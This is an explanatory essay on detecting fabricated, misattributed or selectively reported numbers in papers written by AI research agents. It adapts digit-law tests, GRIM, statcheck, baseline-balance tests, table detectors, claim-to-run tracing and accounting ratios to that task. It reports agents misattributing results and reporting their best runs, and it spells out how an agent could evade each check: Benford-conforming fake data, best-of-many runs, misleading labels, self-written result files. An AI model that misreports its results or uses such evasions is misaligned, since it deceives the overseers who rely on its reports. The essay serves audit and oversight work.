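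Another version of the test works on published summary statistics. Lazebnik and Gorlitsky (2023), in *Can We Mathematically Spot Possible Manipulation of Results in Research Manuscripts*, worked out which digits to expect in means, standard deviations and regression coefficients. They tested their method on 100 public data sets, half of which they had altered by adding random noise. It flagged 36 of the 50 altered sets and 7 of the 50 unaltered ones.

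Lazebnik and Gorlitsky then tested 100 recent papers from leading economics journals. At confidence levels of 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98%, the method flagged 12, 8, 6, 3 and 2 papers. These counts are close to the 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 we would expect by chance if all 100 papers were honest and the confidence levels were accurate. Lazebnik and Gorlitsky nevertheless present the three papers flagged at the 96% level as a disturbing sign of manipulation.

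Specialists in detecting fabricated psychology data have shown little enthusiasm for Benford's law. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, say that the law needs at least 250 observations, ideally ranging from 1 to 100,000, and that psychology data rarely meet these conditions. Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen (2016), in *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, left it out of their combined test for fabrication because they expected it to be little use.

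### Honest AI results that fail the test

Much AI research reports accuracy, the percentage of test questions that a model answers correctly. If every accuracy in a paper lies between 70% and 95%, they all begin with 7, 8 or 9. Under Benford's law, only 15.5% of numbers begin with those digits, and the probability that five results all would is about 1 in 11,000. The test would therefore flag practically every sound paper of this kind.

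The first digits also depend on how the agent presents its results. An accuracy of 92% is an error rate of 8%, and an accuracy of 85% is an error rate of 15%. A paper that reported error rates would have different first digits from one that reported accuracies, even if both described the same runs. Converting dollars to euros doesn't cause this problem, because it multiplies every value by the same factor, whereas converting accuracies to error rates subtracts each value from 100.

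Benford's law doesn't fit some other common numbers in AI papers. Researchers choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) from a short list of customary values. When there is no real effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each first digit occurs about 11% of the time. An agent that honestly reported many null results could therefore look as if it had carelessly made up its numbers.

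Synthetic data cause a similar problem. Horton and colleagues simulated a researcher who invents data by choosing the relationship between two variables in advance. In one set of simulations, the regression output had a MAD 115% to 318% higher than output from real data on incomes and share prices. They treat a higher MAD as a sign of fabrication, but an agent that openly tests a new method on synthetic data may generate its numbers in the same way.

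Later digits avoid some of these difficulties but have their own limits. On a test of 500 questions, each answer is worth 0.2 percentage points, so an accuracy reported to one decimal place must end in an even digit. An auditor who overlooked this would expect odd and even digits equally often. If the number of questions is known, an auditor can check directly whether a reported accuracy is possible, without any digit law.

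### Invented numbers that may pass

The test works on people partly because they tend to spread first digits too evenly when they make numbers up. Language models may not do this. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, gave small open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with more than 1,000 of each kind. They chose the problems so that every digit from 0 to 9 was equally common in the correct answers. The models still produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits instead of 10%.

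The bias was stronger in the errors. Shao and colleagues recorded the first incorrect digit in each wrong answer. For Mistral-7B, these digits closely followed Benford's law.

The models' preference for small digits probably comes from the text they learn from. Shao and colleagues examined a 22-terabyte collection of training text and found that its digits also followed Benford's law. They then identified neurons in the models that favour particular digits, and found that these neurons favoured small digits more overall. When they switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1, the models wrote fewer 1s and corrected between 0.2% and 5% of their answers, depending on the model and task. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because some answers that had been right became wrong. This suggests that these neurons cause some of the errors. It doesn't prove that the training text created the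 preference, and Shao and colleagues don't claim that it does.

If the same bias affects numbers a model makes up, a fabricated list of costs or file sizes could pass the test without any effort to deceive. This is still a guess, because Shao and colleagues studied arithmetic, not invented experiments. The first wrong digit can also appear anywhere in an answer, while the usual test uses only the leading digit of each number. Their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger ones may behave differently.

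When a model invents an accuracy, its preference for certain digits probably matters less than its knowledge of what a result should look like. For a familiar benchmark, it is likely to choose something like 87.3%, which begins with the same digit as many real results. The first-digit test would therefore flag papers with real accuracies as well as papers with invented ones.

An agent could also deliberately fabricate numbers that pass a Benford test. A line of code can generate thousands of numbers spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and their first digits will follow the law. Horton and colleagues argue that a fraudster would find it much harder to produce the desired statistical result and the right digits together. This is reasonable for a person editing a spreadsheet, but an agent could generate many false data sets automatically and keep one that satisfies both.

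### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most of the unsupported numbers in agents' papers seem to be real results attached to the wrong run, so outright invention may not be the main problem. Swapping two results between rows of a table doesn't change how often each digit occurs, so no test of digit frequencies can detect the swap.

Selective reporting leaves almost as little trace. In the earlier example of five equally good methods, reporting only the best score raised the average from 70% to about 71.2%, which left the first digit unchanged. Horton and colleagues likewise say their test can't identify researchers who try different analyses until one gives a significant result, because every number they report comes from a real calculation.

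The test cannot detect some diffuse bias, even in suitable data. The clerk who padded 10,000 invoices by 1% each multiplied every amount by 1.01, which has the same effect on the digits as a change of currency. If the honest invoices followed Benford's law, the padded ones would follow it equally well, and examining a million of them would not help. The test would also miss an agent that made every training run look 1% cheaper. Digit tests can detect only distortions that favour particular digits, such as rounding, repeated values and clusters just below a limit.

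### Logs of tokens, time and cost

Some records from AI research look more promising for Benford's law than its results do. Token counts measure how much text a model reads and writes, in units of about a word or less. One call to a model may use fifty tokens and another several hundred thousand, and run times can vary from seconds to days. The cost of a job is a price multiplied by a quantity, like an invoice total. An agent that logged runs it had never carried out would have to invent many such numbers.

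Models have a maximum input length, and laboratories often stop a job after a fixed time, so an auditor would have to remove the capped values from these records, as Eckhartt and Ruxton did with the animals. If every call begins with the same 2,000-token instructions, short calls will all have counts just above 2,000, producing too many leading 2s. An agent that repeats one standard experiment may also produce thousands of nearly identical run times.

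None of the studies described here tested Benford's law on research agents' logs. The closest evidence is that internet traffic follows the law, which Horton and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work. An auditor would first need genuine logs from similar jobs, recorded by the computing platform rather than the agent, to find out whether their token counts, times and costs follow the law.

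Even then, the test would detect false entries reliably only if they made up a large share of the log or the log were very long. If the genuine entries follow the law exactly, the invented ones begin with each digit equally often, and 10% of entries are invented, a chi-square test needs about 3,700 entries for an 80% chance of flagging the log at the 5% level. If 1% are invented, it needs about 370,000. In a log of that length, the harmless excess of 1s in the earlier payments example would produce a chi-square of 176, more than eleven times the threshold. If small first digits were more common among the agent's invented numbers, as they were among the arithmetic mistakes, the fabrication would be even harder to detect.

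If a platform records token counts and costs for billing, the auditor can do better by checking those records for each run the agent claims to have made. An invented run will have no matching charge, so the auditor can detect even one.

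## Do the reported numbers agree with one another and with the experiment files?

The numbers in a paper constrain one another. Percentages of a whole must add up to 100, and an average must be possible given the stated number of answers. An auditor can test these relationships with only the paper, and a failed check often points to a particular number, which a digit test rarely does. An auditor who also has the experiment files can look for the run behind each number.

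### Averages that cannot occur

Suppose 20 people rate a product in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 3.47. The sum of the ratings must be a whole number. A sum of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a sum of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings can produce 3.47. Nick Brown and James Heathers published this check in 2017 as the GRIM test, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means.

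With 20 answers, a mean can have only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings, so the test would detect about 80% of means invented at random. It detects fewer as the sample grows, and none with 100 or more answers, because every two-decimal mean is then possible.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of those 71, 36 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and found at least one reporting problem in each of the nine.

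A mean that looks impossible for the reported sample size may still be correct. If one of the 20 people skipped the question and the other 19 answers add up to 66, the mean is 3.47, and the paper's only error is not reporting the missing answer. Averages over several questions can also look impossible if the auditor doesn't know how many questions went into them.

GRIM suits AI research fairly well, because accuracy is an average of answers marked right or wrong. GPQA Diamond, a common test of scientific knowledge, has 198 questions. Getting 141 right gives a score of 71.2% and getting 142 right gives 71.7%, so no single run can score 71.5%. But five runs can average 71.5%, with 708 correct answers out of 990. GRIM would therefore flag a correct average if the agent didn't say it had averaged its runs, and it wouldn't catch an agent that reported only its highest-scoring run.

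### Recomputing p-values

Researchers often use a t-test to compare two averages. The test produces a t statistic, which measures the gap between the averages relative to the noise in the data. The t statistic and the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size, together determine the p-value. If a paper reports all three, anyone can check whether they agree.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues automated this check with a program called statcheck in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). The program converts an article to plain text, searches for test results in American Psychological Association (APA) style, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one. It marks a mismatch as an inconsistency, or as a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

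Statcheck allows for rounding. For example, if a paper reports a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.05, statcheck does not flag the result. A t statistic of exactly 2.0 would give a p-value of 0.055, but the reported 2.0 may have been rounded down from 2.049, which gives a p-value just under 0.05.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on about 258,000 results from 16,695 psychology articles. Half of the articles contained at least one inconsistency, and one in eight contained a gross one. Only 9.7% of the individual p-values were inconsistent, and 1.4% grossly so, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*, which cites the study.

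For an auditor who suspects diffuse bias, the most relevant finding is that gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant than among those reported as non-significant. Nuijten and colleagues suggest that this could reflect a systematic bias towards significant results. Such a bias could arise without anyone intending it, because researchers tend to look harder for errors in disappointing results and journals may be more willing to publish papers whose errors make a result significant.

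### The dispute over statcheck's false alarms

In 2016 the statcheck project posted automatic reports on thousands of papers to PubPeer, a public website for comments on published research. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt received two of these reports. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), he reports that 4 of the 18 results flagged in one paper were real mistakes, as was 1 of the 17 flagged in the other.

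Most of the false alarms came from corrected p-values. Researchers often raise their p-values to allow for running several tests or for data that violate a test's assumptions. Schmidt had done this, and statcheck reported errors because the corrected values didn't match the uncorrected ones. A paper that wrongly left out such a correction would have passed. The German Psychological Society (DGP) asked that authors get the chance to check and comment on alleged errors before anyone flags a paper publicly.

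Nuijten and colleagues, who developed statcheck, originally estimated that statistical corrections were too rare to matter. In a follow-up, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), they acknowledged that corrections were more common than they had thought, but found that these did not explain the high error rates. They also reported that statcheck detected between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistencies, depending on the settings, and correctly identified at least 96% of consistent results.

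Schmidt used the same data to argue that statcheck catches only 52% of inconsistencies and that only 60% of its flags are correct. The two sides seem to disagree about whether to count errors in tests that statcheck could not read, which made up 435 of the 1,120 tests in the sample. Statcheck correctly flagged 29 errors and, by Schmidt's estimate, missed 27. Schmidt also estimated that 5% of all tests were inconsistent, so about 22 of the missed errors were probably in the unread tests. Excluding those, statcheck caught 29 of 34 errors, or 85.3%.

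The program wrongly flagged 19 results, only about 3% of the consistent ones it read. But inconsistent results were so uncommon that these 19 made up 40% of all its flags.

A program that reads only one reporting style will miss most results in fields that use other styles. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested statcheck on 187 made-up results and found that it missed those with a semicolon instead of a comma or square brackets instead of round ones. It also mistook many unfamiliar statistics for chi-square values. The test doesn't show how often these errors occur in practice. Papers on AI seldom follow APA style and put most of their results in tables, which statcheck usually can't read, so it would probably find little to check in an agent's paper. A language model could extract results from more formats, as Böschen suggests, but would sometimes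 misread them.

Statcheck may be more useful to authors than to investigators. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from two journals that adopted the program and two that did not, and found a steep fall in inconsistencies at the first two. A research agent could easily run the same check on its drafts. Its p-values would then agree with its test statistics even if it had tried ten analyses and reported the most favourable one.

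### Groups that are too alike

In a randomised medical trial, chance decides which patients get the treatment, so the groups will differ slightly in age, weight and other characteristics before treatment begins. The auditor can calculate how large these differences are likely to be. If each group has 50 patients and their ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the average ages will typically differ by a year or two. They will be within 0.1 years only about 4% of the time. The probability that five unrelated characteristics all match that closely is about 1 in 10 million.

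People who invent trial data often make the groups too similar. The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a test for this that calculates a p-value for each baseline characteristic and combines them into one for the whole trial. In 2012 he applied it to 168 trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, another anaesthetist, and found patterns that were very unlikely to have occurred by chance. A Japanese inquiry that year concluded that Fujii had falsified data in 172 papers.

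Carlisle then tested 5,087 trials from eight journals and published the results in 2017. If every trial were sound and the method's assumptions held, 10% would fall in the most extreme tenth of the scale, where the groups are either unusually alike or unusually different. In fact, 15.2% of the unretracted trials and 43% of the 72 retracted ones did. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the test flagged 8 of the retracted trials and 82 of the 5,015 others.

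Carlisle acknowledged that error, poor methods and legitimate trial designs could account for some of the 82. Some trials, for example, balance their groups on purpose. The calculation also treats the characteristics as unrelated. Tall people tend to be heavy, so if two groups happen to match in height, a match in weight is not a separate coincidence. Mascha, Vetter and Pittet raised this problem in a 2017 appraisal of the method.

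Mislabelled numbers can also trigger an alarm. The standard error describes the uncertainty of an average, and for 50 patients it is about one-seventh of the standard deviation. If a paper labels standard errors as standard deviations, ordinary differences between the groups will look about seven times too large.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* examined 11 of its own trials that the analysis had flagged and found ordinary explanations for ten. The eleventh was PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, in which some sites had not followed the random assignment properly, a real fault but not fraud. The trial's investigators withdrew the paper and published a corrected version in 2018.

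In a later study of 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, Carlisle judged that 44% of trials with individual patient data contained false data, compared with 2% of those without. The two groups weren't strictly comparable, because the journal had at first asked for such data only from certain countries. But access to the data still mattered, because much of what Carlisle found, such as blocks of copied values, can't be seen in a table of averages.

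A version of Carlisle's test could work on some AI experiments. If an agent reports accuracies near 80% on ten separate random samples of 1,000 questions, the scores should have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If they all fall within 0.2 points of one another, the auditor should ask for the files. The comparison would be misleading if the agent had used the same 1,000 questions each time, because a model may give nearly the same answers on every run.

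### Tables whose numbers don't suit their labels

When a language model invents a whole table, it may produce convincing row and column labels but less convincing numbers. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a detector based on this idea. They collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on language processing and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 976 papers on similar topics without running any experiments, so every result in the GPT-4o papers was made up.

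The detector uses a second language model to measure how predictable each table is. It calculates the perplexity of the labels with the numbers removed, then the perplexity of the digits alone. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. A large gap between the two measurements means the table has conventional labels but unusual numbers. Because both measurements come from the same table, an obscure topic should affect the gap less than either measurement alone.

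Huang and colleagues added simpler features, such as the number of rows and columns, the number of decimal places and how often values repeat. About half of the rows in the human tables, but 24% in GPT-4o's invented tables, contained a number that was roughly the difference between two others, as happens when a table lists an improvement over a baseline. The invented tables also had more columns that rose or fell steadily from top to bottom. The detector combines these features across a paper's tables into one score.

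They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random fabricated paper above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best version reached 0.987 on new papers from GPT-4o and 0.883 on 197 papers fabricated by the newer GPT-5.2, which it had not seen in training.

The second figure makes the detector seem more useful for screening than it is. Huang and colleagues set the detector's threshold to flag about 5% of human papers. At that setting, it caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers but only 21.8% of those by GPT-5.2. An auditor who relied on the AUROC would expect it to catch more of the GPT-5.2 papers.

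Their appendix suggests a reason. The gap between labels and digits, which they present as the central signal, achieved an AUROC of only 0.637 to 0.794 by itself, depending on the model used to measure it. The features describing the table's shape, which don't use the table's values, reached 0.963. The detector may therefore have learned mostly the shape of GPT-4o's tables, which could differ with another model or prompt.

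The threshold did not carry over to other human papers either. Huang and colleagues screened 1,469 papers from a leading conference on language processing, and the detector flagged 17, or 1.2%. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 73 even if every paper were genuine. Huang and colleagues treat the 17 as candidates for manual review and make no accusations.

A more basic limitation for research agents is that the detector was trained to separate invented AI papers from genuine human ones, and the data included no papers in which an AI had run real experiments. An agent's paper reporting sound experiments might get a high fabrication score because its layout resembles that of the invented papers. The study also didn't test whether the method can distinguish a biased AI experiment from an unbiased one. Both would contain real measurements, and a bias that moved a result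 from 71% to 72% would barely affect a table's shape or perplexity.

### Tracing a number to its run

When an auditor runs a test of details on an expense claim, the receipt must show the right amount and be for the right purchase. A $40 taxi receipt doesn't support a $40 claim for stationery. Similarly, a 0.91 in a result file supports a paper's reported score of 0.91 only if it came from the method the paper describes.

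In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) built a program that makes this distinction and tested it on the agent-written papers from *Into the Unknown*. The program uses fixed rules and no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files.

It starts by collecting the paper's numerical claims. It ignores whole numbers, because most are counts or years, and numbers with one significant digit, because they match too many unrelated values. For each claim, it records the surrounding words or, if the number is in a table, the row label, column header and caption.

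The program then collects every number and its label from the agent's result files and logs. It leaves out the paper, the code and notes, because an agent's prose isn't evidence that an experiment produced a number. A claim has a value match if some number in the files rounds to the claimed number. For percentages, 0.0804 in a file matches 8.04% in the paper.

Next, the program scores how well the words around the claim fit the label of each matching entry. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words attached to the entry, the context score is

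s = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The top of the fraction counts the words shared by the claim's surrounding text and the entry's label, and the bottom lowers the score of long labels, which would overlap with almost anything. If the claim has 10 words around it, the entry has 5, and 3 are shared, there are 12 different words in total and the score is 3 / √(12 × 10), or about 0.27. An entry with 40 words, 3 of them shared, would score only 0.14. The program excludes entries from bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, then takes the best score among the remaining matches and requires it to be at least 0.12.

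A match can still score high by chance if the files contain thousands of similar numbers with similar labels, so the program repeats the search with ten decoys, false values close to the claimed one. For 0.8749, the decoys range from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If any decoy scores at least as well as the claimed value, the match is weak evidence and the program does not accept it.

Each claim gets one of three verdicts. It is *certified* if its best match scores at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy, *unattributed* if the value is in the files but its best match fails either test, and *untraced* if no usable entry has that value.

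Alfaqeeh and colleagues give two examples. One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries in the files matched, and the better match, 0.87487, was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, and the program certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder (a component that compresses data). That value occurred 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the program left the claim unattributed. Human annotators reached the same conclusions about both numbers.

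### Most unsupported numbers were real ones

To find out how often agents misattribute numbers, people labelled 256 claims from 18 submissions without seeing the program's verdicts. Of these, 45 were not results. Among the other 211, 158 came from the experiment that the paper described, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and 6 were not in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place. They don't classify the 6 missing numbers as fabricated, because an agent may have calculated a number without saving it or quoted it from earlier literature.

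Some agents reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of three. One paper gave the baseline's score as the proposed method's. Another gave 1.57 as its computing overhead, but that number matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken.

Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 claims they both labelled, after one of them revised four labels to follow the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims, five labels changed, all from a more favourable category towards "wrong source". The true share of misattributed numbers may therefore be somewhat higher than reported.

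Like Lee and colleagues' counts, these labels don't show whether the errors made the agents' methods look better. An auditor could find out by looking up the correct value for each misattributed number. If the 47 errors were independent and equally likely to make the agent's method look better or worse, 31 or more would make it look better only about 2% of the time. Numbers copied together from one wrong file would not be independent, so the auditor should count them as a single error.

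### How well the checker works

The table shows how three methods performed on the 211 labelled results. "Unsupported" includes both misattributed numbers and those missing from the files.

| Method | Supported claims accepted (of 158) | Unsupported claims accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Claim-to-evidence checker | 78 | 7 |
| Language model (Claude Opus 5.5) | 150 | 19 |

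Searching the experiment files for a reported value alone catches few unsupported numbers. The files contain so many values that between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, matched one of them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered numbers to make them wrong and searched for those, 88% also matched a value in the files.

Of the 85 claims the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable. The context score accounted for most of the rejections of misattributed numbers. The decoys made the checker less likely to accept an invented value because it happened to match a similar entry. The checker certified 19% of the altered numbers without decoys and 1.3% with them.

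The checker trades coverage for this reliability. After adjustment for the sampling, it certified only 23% of the results in papers not used in its development. Annotators found that 57% of the uncertified claims in those papers were traceable, as were 72% in the papers used for development. The checker often missed traceable claims because a sentence contained several numbers, which diluted the overlap in words, or because another entry had a more similar label. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look at the files, but weak evidence about the agent's honesty.

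The language model received the same guide and candidate entries as the human annotators. It accepted nearly every supported claim, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, almost three times as many as the checker. A number that both the model and the checker accept is very probably sound. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 claims that both accepted were traceable.

An auditor looking for bad numbers may care more about the claims each method turned down. The checker declined to certify 126 claims, of which 46 were unsupported. The language model rejected 42, of which 34 were unsupported. A claim rejected by the language model was therefore more likely to be unsupported, although the model also accepted more unsupported claims than the checker did. The language model also relied on the checker to find the candidate entries, and it could be misled by an agent that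 writes misleading labels.

### Different auditors, different pass rates

Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. Most of the others were too large to check, including 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15. On average, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those by each of the other seven agents.

The benchmark's automated judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity almost as highly as Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers. The judge examined the traceability of only two or three items per submission, usually the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have reported those carefully and been less careful elsewhere, but they did not label enough of its numbers to test this hypothesis. When they read 14 of its uncertified numbers, they found some that were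 traceable but hard to match and others that the agent had worked out while writing and never saved.

The results also depended on which model judged the work. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the submissions with the same checklist and passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed 6 of them. The two judges agreed on 22 of the 30. Both found the fewest failures in work by OpenAI's agents, more in work by Anthropic's, and the most in work by open-weight models, which anyone can download.

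Opus 5.5 was more lenient than the official judge towards all three groups, and most lenient towards Anthropic's agents. The difference between groups was small enough to be chance, though it is what we would expect if Opus 5.5 favoured models from its own developer. The two judges also ran in different software, and nobody determined which was right when they disagreed. The ranking of the three groups therefore has better support than any particular pass rate.

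### Traceable numbers from a biased experiment

A certified number matches a recorded result, but the experiment that produced the result may still be biased. Similarly, the clerk who padded invoices by 1% had a document for every payment. A $400 invoice padded to $404 would match a $404 entry in the ledger, even though the company had overpaid by $4.

An agent can do the equivalent by running its own method more times than the baseline and reporting the best run. If scores average 70% and vary between runs as much as in the earlier example of five methods, the best of 20 runs will average about 71.9%. If the agent runs an equally good baseline only once, the paper will typically show an improvement of almost two points, and the checker can trace both numbers to genuine runs. A bug that inflated scores would also pass the check, because the same inflated score would appear in the result file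 and the paper.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers into their papers directly from the result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent most misattribution and make any remaining mismatch more suspicious. But nearly every number in a biased paper would then pass the check.

Accountants trace ledger entries to receipts to check that recorded payments have evidence behind them, and trace receipts to the ledger to find anything left out. The checker traces only from the paper to the files. An auditor could also list every run in the files and look for each one in the paper, which would expose the other 19 runs in the example if the agent had kept them.

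Checks in both directions depend on files that an agent may have written itself. If the agent invents a score and saves it under a suitable label, the checker will accept the number, much as an auditor might accept a well-forged receipt. The auditor can rule this out only with records that the agent could not have written or changed.

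## What can trend and ratio analysis reveal about a body of AI-run experiments?

An agent can leave its worst runs out of a paper even when every number it reports comes from a real run. An auditor may be able to detect the omission by comparing the processor time the computing platform recorded with the time the reported experiments should have needed. If the recorded time is far higher, the agent probably did work that the paper doesn't mention. Auditors call this kind of test, which compares a recorded figure with an expected one, an analytical procedure.

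### The four steps of an analytical procedure

Suppose an agent reports 400 training runs of one small model. Earlier runs of this model on the same hardware took six hours of processor time each, so the auditor starts by expecting the 400 runs to have taken about 2,400 hours.

Next, the auditor decides how large a difference to tolerate. Restarted jobs and slow machines have changed totals by up to 5% even when the reporting was honest. The auditor wants to detect 40 or more missing runs, which would add at least 10%. A tolerance of 7%, or 168 hours, lies between the two.

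The auditor then compares the expectation with the platform's records, which show 3,300 hours. The extra 900 hours are enough for 150 more runs.

Finally, the auditor checks the platform's list of jobs, which should show whether the agent hid 150 disappointing runs, some jobs crashed halfway, or another project used the same account. The auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing the records, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why 900 hours is close enough.

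Trend analysis bases the expected value of a figure on earlier periods, while ratio analysis bases it on the figure's relationship to another, such as hours per run. Ratios make large and small projects comparable. Accountants have combined several ratios into single scores and tested those scores on thousands of companies.

### The M-score

*The Detection of Earnings Manipulation* (Beneish, 1999) combines eight ratios into a score that accountants now call the M-score. Some ratios measure distortions that manipulation leaves in the accounts, and others measure conditions that might tempt managers to manipulate. Seven of them compare this year with last year, so a value of 1 means no change. The eighth measures accruals, the part of profit that a company has not yet received in cash. Fictitious sales raise accruals because they add to profit but bring in no money.

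M = −4.840 + 0.920 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI

Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*, flags a company as a likely manipulator if its score is above −1.78.

Sunbeam, a US maker of household appliances, inflated its 1997 results. Beneish (2005), in *Sunbeam Corporation*, reproduces the accounts the company first published and the corrected version it issued later. The table shows the formula applied to the first version.

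| Ratio | How to calculate it | Sunbeam, 1997 | Contribution to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receivables (DSRI) | Money owed by customers ÷ sales, this year over last | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Gross margin (GMI) | Share of sales left after the cost of the goods, last year over this | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Asset quality (AQI) | Share of assets that are neither short-term assets nor property and equipment, this year over last | 0.93 | 0.37 |
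| Sales growth (SGI) | Sales, this year over last | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| Depreciation (DEPI) | Rate at which the company writes off its equipment, last year over this | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| Overheads (SGAI) | Selling and administrative costs ÷ sales, this year over last | 0.52 | −0.09 |
| Accruals (TATA) | (Profit − cash from operations) ÷ total assets | 0.117 | 0.55 |
| Debt (LVGI) | Long-term debt and short-term liabilities ÷ total assets, this year over last | 0.80 | −0.26 |

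The contributions add up to 3.01, and subtracting 4.84 gives an M-score of −1.83, which narrowly fails to flag Sunbeam. The corrected accounts give −2.40, so the manipulation raised the score, mostly through accruals and receivables.

Sunbeam's score stayed below the cut-off partly because the company sold about $59 million of its receivables for cash in December 1997. If it had kept them, the change in the receivables ratio alone would have raised the score to −1.61, above the cut-off. Its gross margin also appeared to jump from 8.5% to 28.3%, and a rising margin lowers the score.

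Beneish reported in 1999 that the model identified about half of the manipulators before their manipulation became public. He later put its overall accuracy at about 83%. Nearly all companies are honest, so the model flags roughly 17% of honest ones.

A well-known success of ratio analysis depends on the choice of cut-off. Harrington (2005), in *Formulas for detection*, describes a 1998 analysis from Cornell University that gave the energy company Enron a score of −1.89, three years before its collapse. Harrington counts this as a warning because it is above −2.22, the standard cut-off for a shorter, five-ratio version of the score, but with a cut-off of −1.78 Enron would not have been flagged.

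### The F-score

Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements*, built a similar score from a much larger sample. The sample included 494 company-years in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that a company had overstated its earnings, and 132,967 other company-years. The simplest version of the score uses accruals, changes in receivables and inventory, the share of assets whose value depends heavily on managers' estimates, changes in cash sales and in return on assets, and whether the company raised money from investors.

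The model converts these figures into a probability of misstatement, then divides it by the sample average of 0.37% to get the F-score. Enron's probability in 2000 was 1.02%, so its F-score was 2.76. Its risk was nearly three times the average but still low in absolute terms.

Flagging every company-year with an F-score above 1 catches 68.6% of the misstatements and wrongly flags 36.3% of the other company-years. Raising the cut-off to 2.45 lowers the false-positive rate to 5%, but catches only 18.8% of the misstatements. Some of the false positives may be real manipulation, because the SEC can't investigate every company. The model can learn only what the cases the SEC pursued have in common.

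### How the scores fared later

The M-score flagged the German payments company Wirecard on its 2017 accounts (−1.16), and Wirecard's shares did not collapse until June 2020. It also flagged the Chinese drug company Kangmei during its 2016–2018 fraud. But it missed the US telephone company WorldCom in 2001 (−2.65) and the British construction group Carillion in 2016 (−2.11).

Trend analysis can miss a long-running fraud, because a ratio that compares each year with the one before can return to normal once both years contain false figures. Satyam, an Indian outsourcing company, admitted in January 2009 that it had inflated its profits for many years. Beneish's M-score flagged its accounts for 2006 and 2007, but not for 2008, when the score was −1.84.

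*Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* (Beneish, Lee and Nichols, 2013) found indirect support for the M-score model in data that Beneish had not used to build it. Companies with high M-scores later earned lower stock returns than similar companies with low scores.

Newer models catch more fraud but raise many more false alarms. Beneish and Vorst compared seven models in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (2022). Some nearly doubled the M-score's success rate, according to the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches. But Beneish and Vorst reported that even the best models flagged more than 100 honest companies for each fraud. They concluded that only the M-score and a strict version of the F-score were worth using for investors, though the M-score is Beneish's own model.

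Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025), in *Catch me if you can*, added a score based on Benford's law to the F-score and reported that the combined model was the most accurate of those they compared. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Financial Statement Fraud* (2025) describes a model that includes the M-score and F-score among its inputs. In a sample that was half fraud, it correctly classified 82% of manipulated company-years and 90% of the others. In the full data, however, only about 1 company-year in 1,760 was fraudulent. The model flagged 7 of the 17 years tested for Wirecard.

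### Ratios for research agents

An auditor of AI research could calculate similar ratios from the platform's job records and the agents' code and papers. The table lists five, each with an ordinary explanation the auditor would have to rule out.

| Ratio | Pattern worth investigating | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reported ÷ runs launched | The share is low when the conclusion is favourable | Crashed jobs and quick trials that nobody would report |
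| Processor time ÷ conclusions | The agent spends far longer before accepting an unwelcome result than a welcome one | Surprising results deserve more checking |
| Null results ÷ all projects | One topic has far more or far fewer than another | The questions in one topic are harder |
| Settings tried for the baseline ÷ settings tried for the new method | The agent tries fifty settings for its own method and one for the baseline | Good settings for the baseline are already known |
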